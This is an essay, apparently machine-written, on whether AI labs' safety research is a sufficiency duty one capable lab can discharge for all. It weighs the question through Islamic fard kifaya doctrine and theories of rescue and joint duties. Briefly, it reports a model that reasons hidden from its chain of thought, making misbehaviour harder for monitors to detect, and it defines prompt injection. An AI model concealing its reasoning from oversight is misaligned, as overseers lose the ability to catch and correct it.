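# Is safety research a collective duty that any sufficiently capable AI lab can discharge?

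## Safety research at frontier labs and who might owe it

AI safety research is work on how to understand and test AI systems, align them with human intentions and keep them from causing serious harm. The companies that build the most capable systems do some of this work, alongside universities, public institutes and specialist firms. Once one company publishes a method, its competitors can use it too, which makes safety research look like a task that one company could complete for all of them. If one farmer clears a fallen tree from a village road, the other villagers no longer need to. Rent is different, because one tenant's payment doesn't reduce what the other tenants owe. The question is whether safety research at AI companies is more like clearing the road or paying rent, and so whether a company that does little of it has done wrong when a competitor has done plenty.

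### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. In mid-November 2026, three American companies held the top places on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

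The ranking of models depends on how they are compared. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. On Arena, where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon led, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Fable 5.2 was only seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Such votes reflect users' tastes more than models' ability, as IT之家 cautioned.

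Other companies follow within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first matched the score of a model whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The real lag may be greater, since labs may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. So there is no single "capable lab" for the others to rely on. At least four companies could be described that way, and the group behind them keeps changing.

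California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, classifies AI developers by size instead of by how well their models score. In the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### Four kinds of safety work

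Labs do several different things in the name of safety, and a competitor's work can replace some of them much better than others.

General methods and findings apply beyond the model they were first developed on. A current example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether people can make sense of the individual neurons in a language model. Earlier researchers had mostly thought not, partly because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1%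 of the sampled cases. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama, an open model from Meta, favours the same name, "John", for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. Researchers at one lab thus learned something from another lab's model, and any third lab can now use it, so far as it holds for other models.

Tests of a particular model are different, because the result is a fact about that model. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without setting out its reasoning in its chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. This makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading the working. OpenAI had reported that misbehaviour also became harder to catch this way between its GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Although the results are similar,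 neither company could have learned how its own model behaves from the other's test.

Pre-release tests cover a wide range of risks. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released in September, that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. METR, an outside organisation, ran its own tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the card for the 5.2 models, which cover a similar range, from biological threats to influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material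 that the model reads.

Safeguards on a particular product apply such knowledge. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which is why the company can offer it to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, describes the mechanism, in which a less capable model answers when a user asks about certain risky topics. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests it caught were harmless. Building such a filter is engineering, and it protects only the product that contains it, so a filter on Google's models does not block a dangerous answer from OpenAI's.

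Labs can exercise restraint when they release a model or earlier, during development. For example, organisations that want to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research currently have to apply through a verification programme. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how American competition law could make room for labs to cooperate. One option it lists is an agreement to pause development if a model breaches certain safety thresholds.

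General research and model tests are both safety research in the strict sense, because both aim to find something out. Safeguards and restraint apply what a lab has found, though the same staff may well do both the research and the applied work.

### Public goods, free-riding, duplication and diffusion of responsibility

A public good, such as clean air, is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of AI safety fits this description. Knowledge fits it best. The computing power, money and skilled people needed to produce that knowledge are ordinary scarce resources, as Blomquist and colleagues noted, and a company can keep a finding to itself for a time. A finding that a few labs share only among themselves is closer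 to a club good, like a satellite network that serves subscribers.

Safety research becomes a public good mostly through publication. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and released the code and an interactive demonstration. A competitor can download the tool without limiting Anthropic's own use of it. However, labs do not release everything, and some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives a company or a government a reason to keep it private.

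Free-riding means benefiting from a good that others provide while contributing less than one could. A lab that invests in safety bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each lab has a reason to wait for the others. Blomquist and colleagues argued that if several labs wait, total investment in safety falls below what would be best for everyone.

The opposite problem is duplication, where two parties do a job that needed only one. Felstead lists avoiding it as one reason for labs to exchange alignment methods. But some overlap is useful, as the neuron research shows. Thirteen days before Shone and Dunlap published, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is not a frontier lab. The two teams studied much the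 same question with different methods, so their agreement is worth more than either result alone.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each party feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. For example, when the power fails in a street, every household may assume that a neighbour has phoned the electricity company, so nobody phones. Unlike free-riding, this does not require anyone to be selfish. Blomquist and colleagues warned of a related "dilution of responsibility" that can set in when people treat a problem as global from the outset, and suggested building up from national and regional rules that make clear who is responsible for what. Their warning concerns governments and institutions, so it is a reason to look for the same effect among labs but not evidence that it occurs there.

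### Two versions of the thesis and a rival view

Suppose for the moment that one capable lab has done enough safety research. What counts as enough is a hard question, and depends partly on how different labs' contributions add up.

On the strong thesis, the other labs then owe no safety research. They may still have to put safeguards on their products or hold back a dangerous model, since neither is research.

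Under the weak thesis, the other labs owe no further general research. Each must still test its own models, put safeguards on them, and disclose to the public or a regulator what the tests found and what has gone wrong since.

On the rival view, every lab owes its own share of safety research regardless of what other labs do, though a competitor's success may change what is worth studying.

Suppose a lab publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and this completes the general research that the group owed. Under the strong thesis, a second lab could then close its safety research department. Under the weak thesis, it could close the part that does general research, but would have to run the new method on each of its own models, act on the results and report them. Under the rival view, it would have to keep funding general research, perhaps on a problem the new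 method doesn't address.

The strong thesis is appealing because everyone can use general knowledge once it exists. It looks much weaker for testing, because a test of Mythos 5.2 does not examine the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. A defender could reply that others can test a lab's models. METR tested an Anthropic model, and Felstead cites a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI took part in an exchange of safety evaluations. That is true, but somebody still has to test each new model. The strong thesis therefore requires the capable lab, or someone else, to test every lab's models, which is far more than doing enough research and publishing it.

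OpenAI's Charter, which Felstead quotes, comes close to the idea that one actor's success can count for all, but it gives the strong thesis little support. The company "will also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That mission is to ensure that such systems benefit everyone, which is much broader than research, and OpenAI must still contribute to fulfil it. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to the goal and start assisting it, so a lab that keeps this promise would still have work to do.

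California's law places its duties on each company separately. A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with its own safety framework, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to another firm, ZwillGen. A competitor's report does not satisfy this duty. But these duties cover a company's own models and conduct, not general research, so they are compatible with both the weak thesis and the rival view. Blomquist and colleagues insist that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading developers, which is also compatible with both. The two views agree that developers are accountable for their own models but disagree about general research.

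This disagreement affects how we judge what labs do. Under either version of the thesis, a lab may stop its general safety research once another lab has done enough, but under the rival view it would be free-riding. Duplicated research is more than anyone owed if the thesis is right, whereas on the rival view it is the normal result of each lab doing its share. A lab that follows the thesis may also stop too early because it wrongly believes that others have done enough or soon will, a risk the rival view avoids.

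### What labs ought to do and what they will do

All three positions are about what labs ought to do, which is a separate question from what they will do given money, rivalry and law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) addresses only what labs will do, using a model in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. In the model, the risk is 75.0% when the labs race. It falls to 53.6% if a rule makes every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, and to 4.1% under a common limit on capability research chosen for the labs' joint benefit. These figures illustrate how far labs that each follow their own interest can end up from what would suit them all, but they are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions, such as that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research.

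A lab's incentives do not directly show whether it has a duty to do safety research. A lab may owe research that competition discourages, and skipping the research does not show that it owed none. A company may also fulfil its duty while studying safety only to reassure its customers. Incentives bear on the moral question mainly through the commercial cost of safety work. People in the industry object that a lab which slows down may lose its lead to a rival, and a heavy enough loss might limit what anyone could fairly demand of one lab acting alone. Anyone making this argument would have to make it separately for each kind of safety work, since publishing a finding about neurons costs a company far less than holding back its best model.

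## Duties that are met for everyone when enough people act

Both the strong and the weak thesis assume that one party can fulfil a duty for others who do nothing, as with the fallen tree on the village road. Such a duty, called a sufficiency duty, falls on a group and has two clauses. Under the release clause, once enough members have acted, nobody owes anything more. Under the liability clause, if too few act, every member who could have acted but did not is at fault.

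Suppose moving the tree takes four people and twenty villagers are fit to help. If four turn up, the other sixteen do nothing wrong by staying home. If only three turn up, the other seventeen are all at fault, even though one more would have been enough. None of them can escape blame by pointing out that sixteen others stayed home too. Without the liability clause, each of them could use that defence, and nobody would be to blame for the blocked road.

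### The Islamic doctrine of fard kifaya

The most developed account of such duties comes from Islamic law. Jurists distinguish *fard 'ayn*, an obligation on each individual, such as the daily prayers, from *fard kifaya*, an obligation of sufficiency. *The Communal Obligation (Al-Wajib 'ala al-Kifayah)*, by the Jordanian mufti Miqdadi (2026), summarises several centuries of debate about *fard kifaya*. On the usual definition, the duty falls on everyone but lapses once some people perform it. Everyone sins if nobody performs it, and all earn the reward for fulfilling an obligation if everyone takes part.

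The standard example is a funeral. Somebody has to wash the body, shroud it, pray over it and bury it. A few neighbours can do this on behalf of the whole town, but if nobody does, the whole town has sinned.

Al-Ghazali, a jurist and theologian who died in 1111, applied the same idea to knowledge. In *The Book of Knowledge* he argued that medicine and arithmetic are sufficiency duties because a community would be in serious trouble without them. He said the same of farming, weaving and tailoring. Once a community has one competent practitioner, no one else has a duty to learn the subject. The duty covers only what the community needs, so al-Ghazali considered the finer points of medicine worth studying but not obligatory.

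Al-Ghazali also complained that many towns had no Muslim doctor but were crowded with jurists, who justified their studies as a collective duty. He suspected that medicine was unpopular because it did not lead to managing endowments, holding orphans' money or serving in government. His complaint makes sense only if each task is a separate duty, so that extra jurists do not make up for a missing doctor. By the same reasoning, if every lab worked on interpretability and none worked on some equally necessary problem, all of them would be at fault for neglecting that problem, however good their interpretability research was.

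Whether a second person can add anything by doing the same thing depends on the task. Once someone has rescued a drowning swimmer, there is nothing left for others to do. When a territory needs defending, each soldier adds something that the others have not supplied, and every available person is called on. With scholarship and the funeral prayer, as Miqdadi explains, each repetition brings a new benefit. People who join in later therefore still fulfil an obligation, although they may stay away if others are already doing the task. Most safety research seems closest to scholarship, since a second study of the same question usually adds something.

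### Whom the duty binds

Most jurists hold that the duty falls on everyone able to perform it. According to Miqdadi, the Mu'tazila, a rationalist school of theology, held that it falls only on some unspecified members of the group. They argued that if everyone had to act, the duty could end only when everyone had acted, but that it ends when a few have.

This argument is weak, because a duty can fall on several people and still end when one of them performs it. Debts often work this way. If three people borrow money on terms that make each liable for the whole sum, the lender can demand it from any of them, and once one of them pays in full, none of them owes the lender anything.

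Al-Ghazali had a more practical objection to the Mu'tazilite view. If a command is addressed to an unnamed "someone", nobody can tell that they have to obey it, and it is hard to see why the people it was not addressed to should bear any sin when nobody acts. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi added that a command to everyone gives each person a motive to act. The majority view also fits the liability clause better, because if the duty to clear the road had fallen on only four unnamed villagers, there would be no basis for blaming seventeen.

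On the majority view, even people who cannot do the task themselves must urge others to do it. Someone who can't swim should at least shout for someone who can. Similarly, a company too small to carry out a safety research project might still have to press larger companies to do it.

### What a person must believe before standing aside

People often have to decide whether to help without knowing what others have done. Ibn Qudamah, who died in 1223, considered a man who learns of a death and doubts whether anyone has started to prepare the body. He wrote that on the majority view the man must go and find out, because he knows the obligation exists and doubt alone cannot remove it. On the Mu'tazilite view the man can stay at home, since the command may never have been meant for him.

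Miqdadi objects that this would encourage apathy, since anybody could claim not to be one of the people intended. He also thinks Ibn Qudamah asked about the wrong state of mind. The law requires a reasonable assumption that others have acted, meaning a belief for which the person has good grounds. Doubt is not enough, but the law does not require certainty, which would be a great burden.

That standard has an awkward result, which the jurists accepted. Al-Qarafi wrote that if two groups each reasonably assume that the other has performed the task, the obligation lapses for both. Al-Isnawi, a fourteenth-century jurist, agreed and added that if every group assumes nobody has acted, all of them must act and all sin if they don't. If only one group assumes the task is done, the obligation lapses for that group and the other must act. So a body may lie unburied without anybody being at fault,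 which contradicts the liability clause as stated above.

The contradiction disappears if we distinguish having an excuse from having discharged the duty. If two households each reasonably believe the other has arranged the burial, both have an excuse, but neither has discharged the duty, and the body still has to be buried. A household that learns the truth loses its excuse and must act, which fits al-Isnawi's principle that a person's responsibility changes with what they reasonably believe. The liability clause should therefore cover only those who could have acted, did not, and had no good reason to believe that enough others had.

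How demanding the duty is depends on what counts as a good reason to think others are meeting it. A villager who sees the dead man's brothers arrive with a shroud has good reason to assume they will bury him. A lab can find out far more, because its staff can read a competitor's paper, run the released code on their own models and see which problems the work leaves untouched. For a lab, then, a general impression that others are working on safety is closer to doubt than to a reasonable assumption.

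Starting a task does not discharge a collective duty, because the person who starts it may not finish. *Introduction aux règles fondamentales et arabes*, an Arabic work on the principles of law, discusses two people who pray over the same body, one of whom begins before the other has finished. Both prayers count as obligatory, because starting the first did not discharge the duty. By the same logic, a lab that announces a research programme has not yet released other labs from theirs. The announcement may give them a reason to wait, but if the programme fails or the company closes it, they still have the duty.

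### When the duty falls on one person

A sufficiency duty becomes an individual duty when only one person can perform it. Miqdadi's example is a doctor in a remote village with no other medical professional. The doctor can't leave the work to others because nobody else can do it. The duty to defend a territory likewise becomes individual for every capable person if the army would be too small without them.

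The jurists also held that starting a task can oblige a person to finish it, depending on the task. A soldier may not leave the line once the battle has begun, because this would break the army's morale. Someone who has begun the funeral prayer must complete it out of respect for the dead, even though others could have prayed instead. But a student may give up a subject halfway if others are carrying it on. The jurists reasoned that each topic in a field stands by itself, unlike the parts of a prayer.

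Research at a lab would normally fall under the rule for students, so a lab could drop a line of safety research that others were continuing. This would be less clear if the others had relied on the lab to finish. Suppose a lab persuades two competitors to leave a problem to it, then quietly closes the project a year later. Stopping would then do the kind of damage that explains the rules for soldiers, and the lab would at least have to warn the competitors in time for them to take over.

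A person's individual duty may conflict with a sufficiency duty. Some jurists put the individual duty first, so a pilgrim should not break off an obligatory circuit of the Kaaba to join a funeral prayer. Others, including al-Juwayni, ranked the sufficiency duty higher because whoever performs it saves the whole community from sin. Miqdadi thinks the priority depends on what is at stake, so that saving a drowning person justifies missing the time for prayer but joining a funeral prayer does not.

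Under the weak thesis, labs have both kinds of duty. Each lab must test its own models, and all labs together must ensure that someone does the general research. Al-Ghazali thought that the jurists of his day used their service to the community as an excuse for neglecting their personal duties. A lab could make the same mistake by publishing many papers on alignment while rushing the tests of its next model.

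### Work that others cannot rely on

If one doctor is enough for a village, presumably the villagers must be able to trust that doctor. The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi set a similar condition for religious scholarship. According to the Yaqeen Institute, an American organisation for Islamic research, he held that the duty to seek knowledge also falls on people who openly disobey religious law, but that their studies do not release anyone else from the duty, because the community has to reject their fatwas, or legal opinions.

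Al-Mawardi's condition concerns scholars whose opinions the law disqualifies, and jurists did not simply extend it to all unreliable work. *Introduction aux règles fondamentales et arabes* asks whether a funeral prayer by one untrustworthy person is enough, and gives an argument on each side without settling the question. The argument against is that such a person's word is not acceptable evidence, and some parts of the prayer are known only to the one who prays. The argument for is that a sinner's prayer is valid in itself, and a Muslim is presumed to have performed it properly.

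It makes sense to be stricter about scholarship than about prayer, because a legal opinion is useful only if people can act on it, while a valid prayer benefits the dead whatever the neighbours think of the person who said it. Safety research is like the legal opinion, since its purpose is to give people knowledge they can use to make AI systems safer. If a lab keeps a finding secret, or publishes it with too little detail for anyone to check, the other labs are hardly better off and cannot treat the duty as discharged.

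Al-Mawardi's condition depends on the scholar's character because people who ask for a fatwa usually cannot work out the answer themselves. Labs, however, can often check a finding directly. When Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code of their interpretability tool, researchers elsewhere no longer had to take Anthropic's word for how well it works. A lab with a poor reputation could therefore still release others from the duty to do a piece of research if it published enough for them to repeat it. The lab's honesty matters much more when outsiders cannot repeat the work, for instance because it requires an unreleased model.

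The Arabic work also reports disagreement about whether a child's prayer suffices, which depends on whether a child old enough to understand is really worshipping or only practising. This raises the question of whether someone who does not have a duty can discharge it for those who do. In research, they should usually be able to. Goodfire is not a frontier lab, but its finding about neurons is as useful to OpenAI as it would be if Google had made it.

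### Individual, joint, corporate and fair-share duties

A sufficiency duty can easily be confused with other duties that involve several people, of which an individual duty is the simplest to tell apart. Every driver must keep their own brakes in working order, even if everyone else on the street has done so, because good brakes on one car do not stop another. Clearing a road is different because everybody can use the road once it is clear.

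A joint duty is one that several agents hold together because none could fulfil it alone. Suppose two hikers find an injured man who needs carrying on a stretcher. If one refuses, the other cannot carry him and is not to blame for that, although she may have to go for help. If the man needed only a phone call, either hiker could make it, and if one refused, the other would have the whole duty.

The two kinds can overlap. Lifting the fallen tree takes four people acting together, but once any four have lifted it, the other sixteen owe nothing. Safety research may well be similar. One lab could probably develop a particular testing method alone, but other problems may need models, data or computing power that no single company has. One lab's work on those problems could not release the others from their duty.

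Some duties belong to an organised body that can make decisions as a unit. If a town council is responsible for a bridge, the council must pay for repairs and find a builder. A councillor who owns a crane does not have to mend the bridge herself, but if it collapses, she answers for how she voted and what she failed to raise. Frontier labs do not form such a body, because they have no common budget or vote and none can order another to take on a task, though a public authority might. Saying that "the industry" has a duty therefore achieves little unless it also means that particular companies do.

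A duty to give a fair share is the one most easily mistaken for a sufficiency duty. Suppose five farmers share a well and have agreed to split the cost of repairs equally. When the pump breaks, one of them pays for a new one. If their only duty were to get the well repaired, all five would now have met it. But the other four each still owe a fifth of the cost, because they also had a duty not to leave one neighbour with the bill.

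In Islamic law, the person who performs a sufficiency duty earns a religious reward, while the others, as Miqdadi puts it, are spared both the hardship and the sin. The reward partly compensates that person for carrying the burden for everyone. A lab that pays for everyone's safety research is not guaranteed any such reward, so free-riding by its competitors may be unfair to it even if all the necessary research gets done.

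The rival view could therefore mean two things. It could mean that every lab has an individual duty to do safety research, just as every driver has a duty to maintain their brakes, so a competitor's success would never reduce what a lab owes. Or it could mean that the labs must split a common burden fairly, so a lab that had done no research might be able to meet its duty by paying some of the costs of a lab that had done a great deal. The individual reading is harder to defend for general research, because it implies that a lab would have to continue even when further work had no value to anyone. The fair-share reading avoids this problem, and it is compatible with the release clause if the clause releases labs only from doing the research and not from sharing its cost.

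### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the best-known promise by an AI company that resembles a release clause. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

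The promise partly resembles a sufficiency duty. What OpenAI should do depends on what another project has achieved, and any project that meets the conditions will do. The requirement that the project be safety-conscious also resembles the reliability condition, because OpenAI would not step aside for just any project.

But the promise is about building AGI. It also takes effect before the other project is finished, when a sufficiency duty would not yet have been met. And it has nothing like a liability clause, since no other company made the promise and nobody would be at fault under it if no safe AGI were ever built.

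In a separate sentence immediately before the promise to step aside, the Charter commits OpenAI to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to encouraging other developers to adopt it. Nothing in that sentence ends the commitment once a competitor has done the work. A defender of the strong thesis could argue that research is no longer "required" once somebody else has completed it. That reading is possible, but it would be odd for OpenAI to spell out in detail when it would stop competing and leave such an important exception to one word.

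It is unclear how much the promise to step aside still means. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that it does not mention stepping aside for another project. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote instead about sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds all the power. Euronews concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the evidence does not establish this. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June 2026, and leaving a promise out of a new document does not necessarily withdraw it. Even so, the omission makes it harder for other labs to count on the promise.

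Even if OpenAI means to keep its word, the clause would be hard to apply. It was written for a situation in which one careful project is visibly ahead of the others. When several labs are close together at the top, each could claim to be the safety-conscious one. OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a direct competitor was both near to AGI and careful enough to deserve its help, and it would have a strong commercial interest in deciding that the competitor was not.

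## Who holds the duty, and what is owed when others do nothing

Suppose a bather is drowning while several strong swimmers watch from the beach. Any one of them could rescue the bather at little risk, and a second swimmer would add nothing. The political theorist David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, uses cases like this to work out what each person owes when many could help. Under the strong thesis, labs are in the same position as the swimmers, because several are able to do the safety research and one is enough.

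Miller considers two other kinds of rescue. In the first, nobody can succeed alone. In the second, one person could manage alone, but the burden would be high, though acceptable, and several people could divide it fairly. Much safety research probably resembles the second kind, since one rich lab could perhaps fund a programme that four labs would find much easier to pay for together.

### Two views of the beach

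Miller starts with a lone passer-by. A person in serious danger has a right to be rescued by someone who can do it with little sacrifice. The duty is one of justice, so others may use reasonable force to make the rescuer act. For example, a non-swimmer could threaten to throw an idle swimmer's camera into the sea. Many people in the world could help a given victim, but Miller argues that the duty falls on the passer-by because of closeness. The victim depends on the one person nearby, usually meets that person face to face, and is within the space for which that person takes some responsibility.

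When several swimmers are close, closeness doesn't determine which of them should go. Miller concludes that the duty falls on them as a group, and that each must first help decide who will go. They might draw straws or coordinate without speaking, as when two people each take an oar and a third pushes the boat out. Whoever the group fairly chooses then owes the rescue as a matter of justice. If the others choose Darren because they are prejudiced against people like him, he has no duty of justice to go.

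Miller rejects the alternative view, that anyone who can save the bather without unreasonable sacrifice has a duty to do so. On this view, each swimmer on the beach individually has the duty, because each could carry out the rescue. The presence of the others may obscure this duty but does not cancel it. Once somebody dives in, or the group chooses somebody who will, the duty lapses for the rest. Most Islamic jurists understood *fard kifaya* according to this every-swimmer view, which directly fits the release and liability clauses of a sufficiency duty.

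The two views differ on the duty of Alice, who tries to get the bystanders to agree on a rescuer and offers to go if chosen. The others are too indifferent or stubborn to agree. On the every-swimmer view, Alice must now swim, and she wrongs the bather if she stays on the beach. On Miller's view, the duty of justice remains with the group, though Alice has a strong moral reason to go and perhaps a humanitarian duty. She could then be at fault for staying, but the bather would have no claim against her, and normally nobody could force her to go.

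To support this, Miller imagines that Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it. Each owes half the repair bill, and if Ben refuses to pay, Charles does not owe Ben's half. The comparison doesn't work well for a single bather, because Alice cannot carry out half a rescue. Miller accepts that the members of some groups have to cover for each other's defaults, as the three borrowers in the last section did, but denies that strangers on a beach are such a group. The strangers have agreed to nothing, but the duty of rescue never depended on agreement, so the lack of one cannot show how far the duty extends. The every-swimmer view is more convincing where one person must do the whole task or leave it undone.

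Miller warns against applying the duty of rescue to large problems such as global poverty, where it is unclear from the start who is responsible. The warning applies to labs too, because no lab is standing next to the victim of a future AI accident. A lab's duty therefore needs some other basis, such as having helped to create the danger.

Part of the account does apply to labs. Miller allows that the operator of a distant drone might have a duty of rescue if no other drone were in the area, because the victim would depend on that operator alone. A lab with an unreleased model is in a similar position, because outsiders can examine the model only if the lab lets them. Each lab is therefore like a lone rescuer when it comes to testing its own models, but only one of several possible rescuers when it comes to general research. The weak thesis also distinguishes between these two kinds of work.

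### Whether a set of rivals can have a duty

Miller assigns the duty to the group on the beach, but the philosopher Stephanie Collins denies that such a group can have one. She argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. In *Group Duties*, a reply to critics of her 2019 book of the same name, she explains that the members of a group agent must be committed to following a decision procedure, each must have some input into it, and each must be able to act for the group in carrying out the results.

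Most adults have duties, but babies and dogs don't. Collins thinks the best explanation is that adults can make decisions in light of their duties. A crowd on a beach makes no decisions, although each person in it does, so by this reasoning the crowd has no duties either. Collins acknowledges that this kind of argument is never conclusive, since someone may find a better explanation.

On this account, each person on the beach still has a duty to respond to what the others do. If a rescue takes two people, three are present, and it is unclear who should stand back, Collins holds that each must act until enough people are acting, and that the third must then keep out of the way. This is very close to the release clause and does not require the group to have a duty of its own.

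Miller replies that Collins accepts a duty to form an organised group, and that this duty makes sense only as a way of carrying out a duty of rescue the bystanders already have. The reply is not decisive. Collins thinks the value of the outcome and what the people can achieve explain why each of them must act. If a child goes missing, for example, the neighbours may have to organise a search, and the danger to the child seems reason enough.

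Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, also objects to group duties on practical grounds. Telling "humanity" to stop climate change demands action from something that cannot act, without making clear what each person should do. There are two exceptions, in which a claim about a group is short for a claim about every member. The first is when success needs everybody, as when a supermarket will ban plastic bags only if no customer complains, and the second is when every contribution helps, as with donations for mosquito nets. When a few people would be enough, Lawford-Smith thinks it is a mistake to assign the duty to an uncoordinated group.

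If each additional piece of safety research makes AI somewhat safer, research is like the mosquito nets, and "the labs should do safety research" would mean that every lab should do some, which is the rival view. If research could reach a point where more of it added nothing important, it would be more like the beach.

A single lab can have duties on any of these accounts, because a company can make decisions. The labs as a set cannot make decisions, as the last section noted, so if Collins is right, only the individual labs have duties, including a duty to try to coordinate with the others. The sufficiency duty is consistent with this view if we treat it as a duty that every able lab has until enough of them have acted.

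### Duties that nobody could fulfil alone

Some philosophers think that strangers can share a duty without forming a group agent. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, describes five passers-by at a car accident. Two keep other traffic away, one phones for help, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None could have saved the driver alone, so none had an individual duty to do so, and the five were not an organised body that could have had the duty. Schwenkenbecher concludes that they had it jointly.

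This account makes better sense of blame when the passers-by all walk away. If each had only a duty to do their own part, nobody failed in a duty to save the driver, because nobody had one. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, finds this hard to accept in similar cases, because people who leave a victim to die seem responsible for the death. The paper also allows for joint duties among several organised bodies, so the account could in principle apply to companies.

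Joint duties also help with a problem about conditional promises. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, imagines two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that takes two people to lift. If each has a duty to lift only if the other does, both can walk away without breaking any duty, since neither condition is met. Similarly, two labs that each promise to expand their safety research if the other does could both keep their promises without expanding it.

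Schwenkenbecher's solution is for each hiker to start from the best result they could achieve together and then take a step towards it. In a variation, the two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has a red button, and the trapped hiker goes free only if both press theirs. Each should press, although neither knows what the other will do.

Whether this account covers a case where one lab is enough depends on how strictly we define a joint duty. Schwenkenbecher wrote in 2013 that two people have a joint duty to dance "provided that none of them could perform that dance alone". The 2019 paper likewise concerns tasks that take at least two people. A group can have more helpers than the task needs, as when dozens of commuters in Perth pushed a train away from a man trapped beside the platform. But if one person could have moved the train, the commuters would not have had a joint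 duty in this sense.

One lab's work could never discharge a joint duty of this kind, so the strong thesis needs the every-swimmer view instead, on which each able lab has a duty to do the research until someone has done it.

A later definition, in Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), also covers cases where individual action is "insufficient for doing what is morally optimal". Perhaps one lab could do all the research adequately, but several would do it better by bringing different methods. The labs could then have a joint duty, but no single lab could discharge it, since its work would fall short of the best result.

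Safety research also lacks some of the features that make joint duties plausible. According to Schwenkenbecher, the people involved must be a definite group who can coordinate fairly easily, and it must be clear what they have to do and when they have finished. The leading labs are few and can easily contact one another, which makes them better candidates than humanity as a whole. But it is much harder to say when safety research is finished than when a car has been lifted off a motorcyclist.

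### From a shared duty to one lab's share

Even if the labs share a duty, that does not determine how much each of them must do. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares the problem to dividing a birthday cake. Ten guests, including Fernando, together have a claim to the whole cake. It follows that Fernando should get a tenth only if we also assume, as most people would without noticing, that the guests should have equal pieces.

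Suppose a student climate society has a duty to organise a protest. Members have to get permission, run the publicity and paint a banner, but the society's duty does not settle who does which. Working that out requires a further premise, which Schulz calls a distributive scheme. The scheme turns the group's duty into contributory duties, meaning what each member must do because the group has a duty.

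The way labs divide the work can greatly change what each one owes. Suppose three labs together owe sixty research projects of equal size. If they divide the projects equally, each owes twenty. If they divide them in proportion to computing power, and the labs have computing power in the ratio three to two to one, they owe thirty, twenty and ten. A lab that has finished twenty projects has done its share under equal division. Under division by computing power, the largest lab would still owe ten after finishing twenty, while the smallest would have done twice its share.

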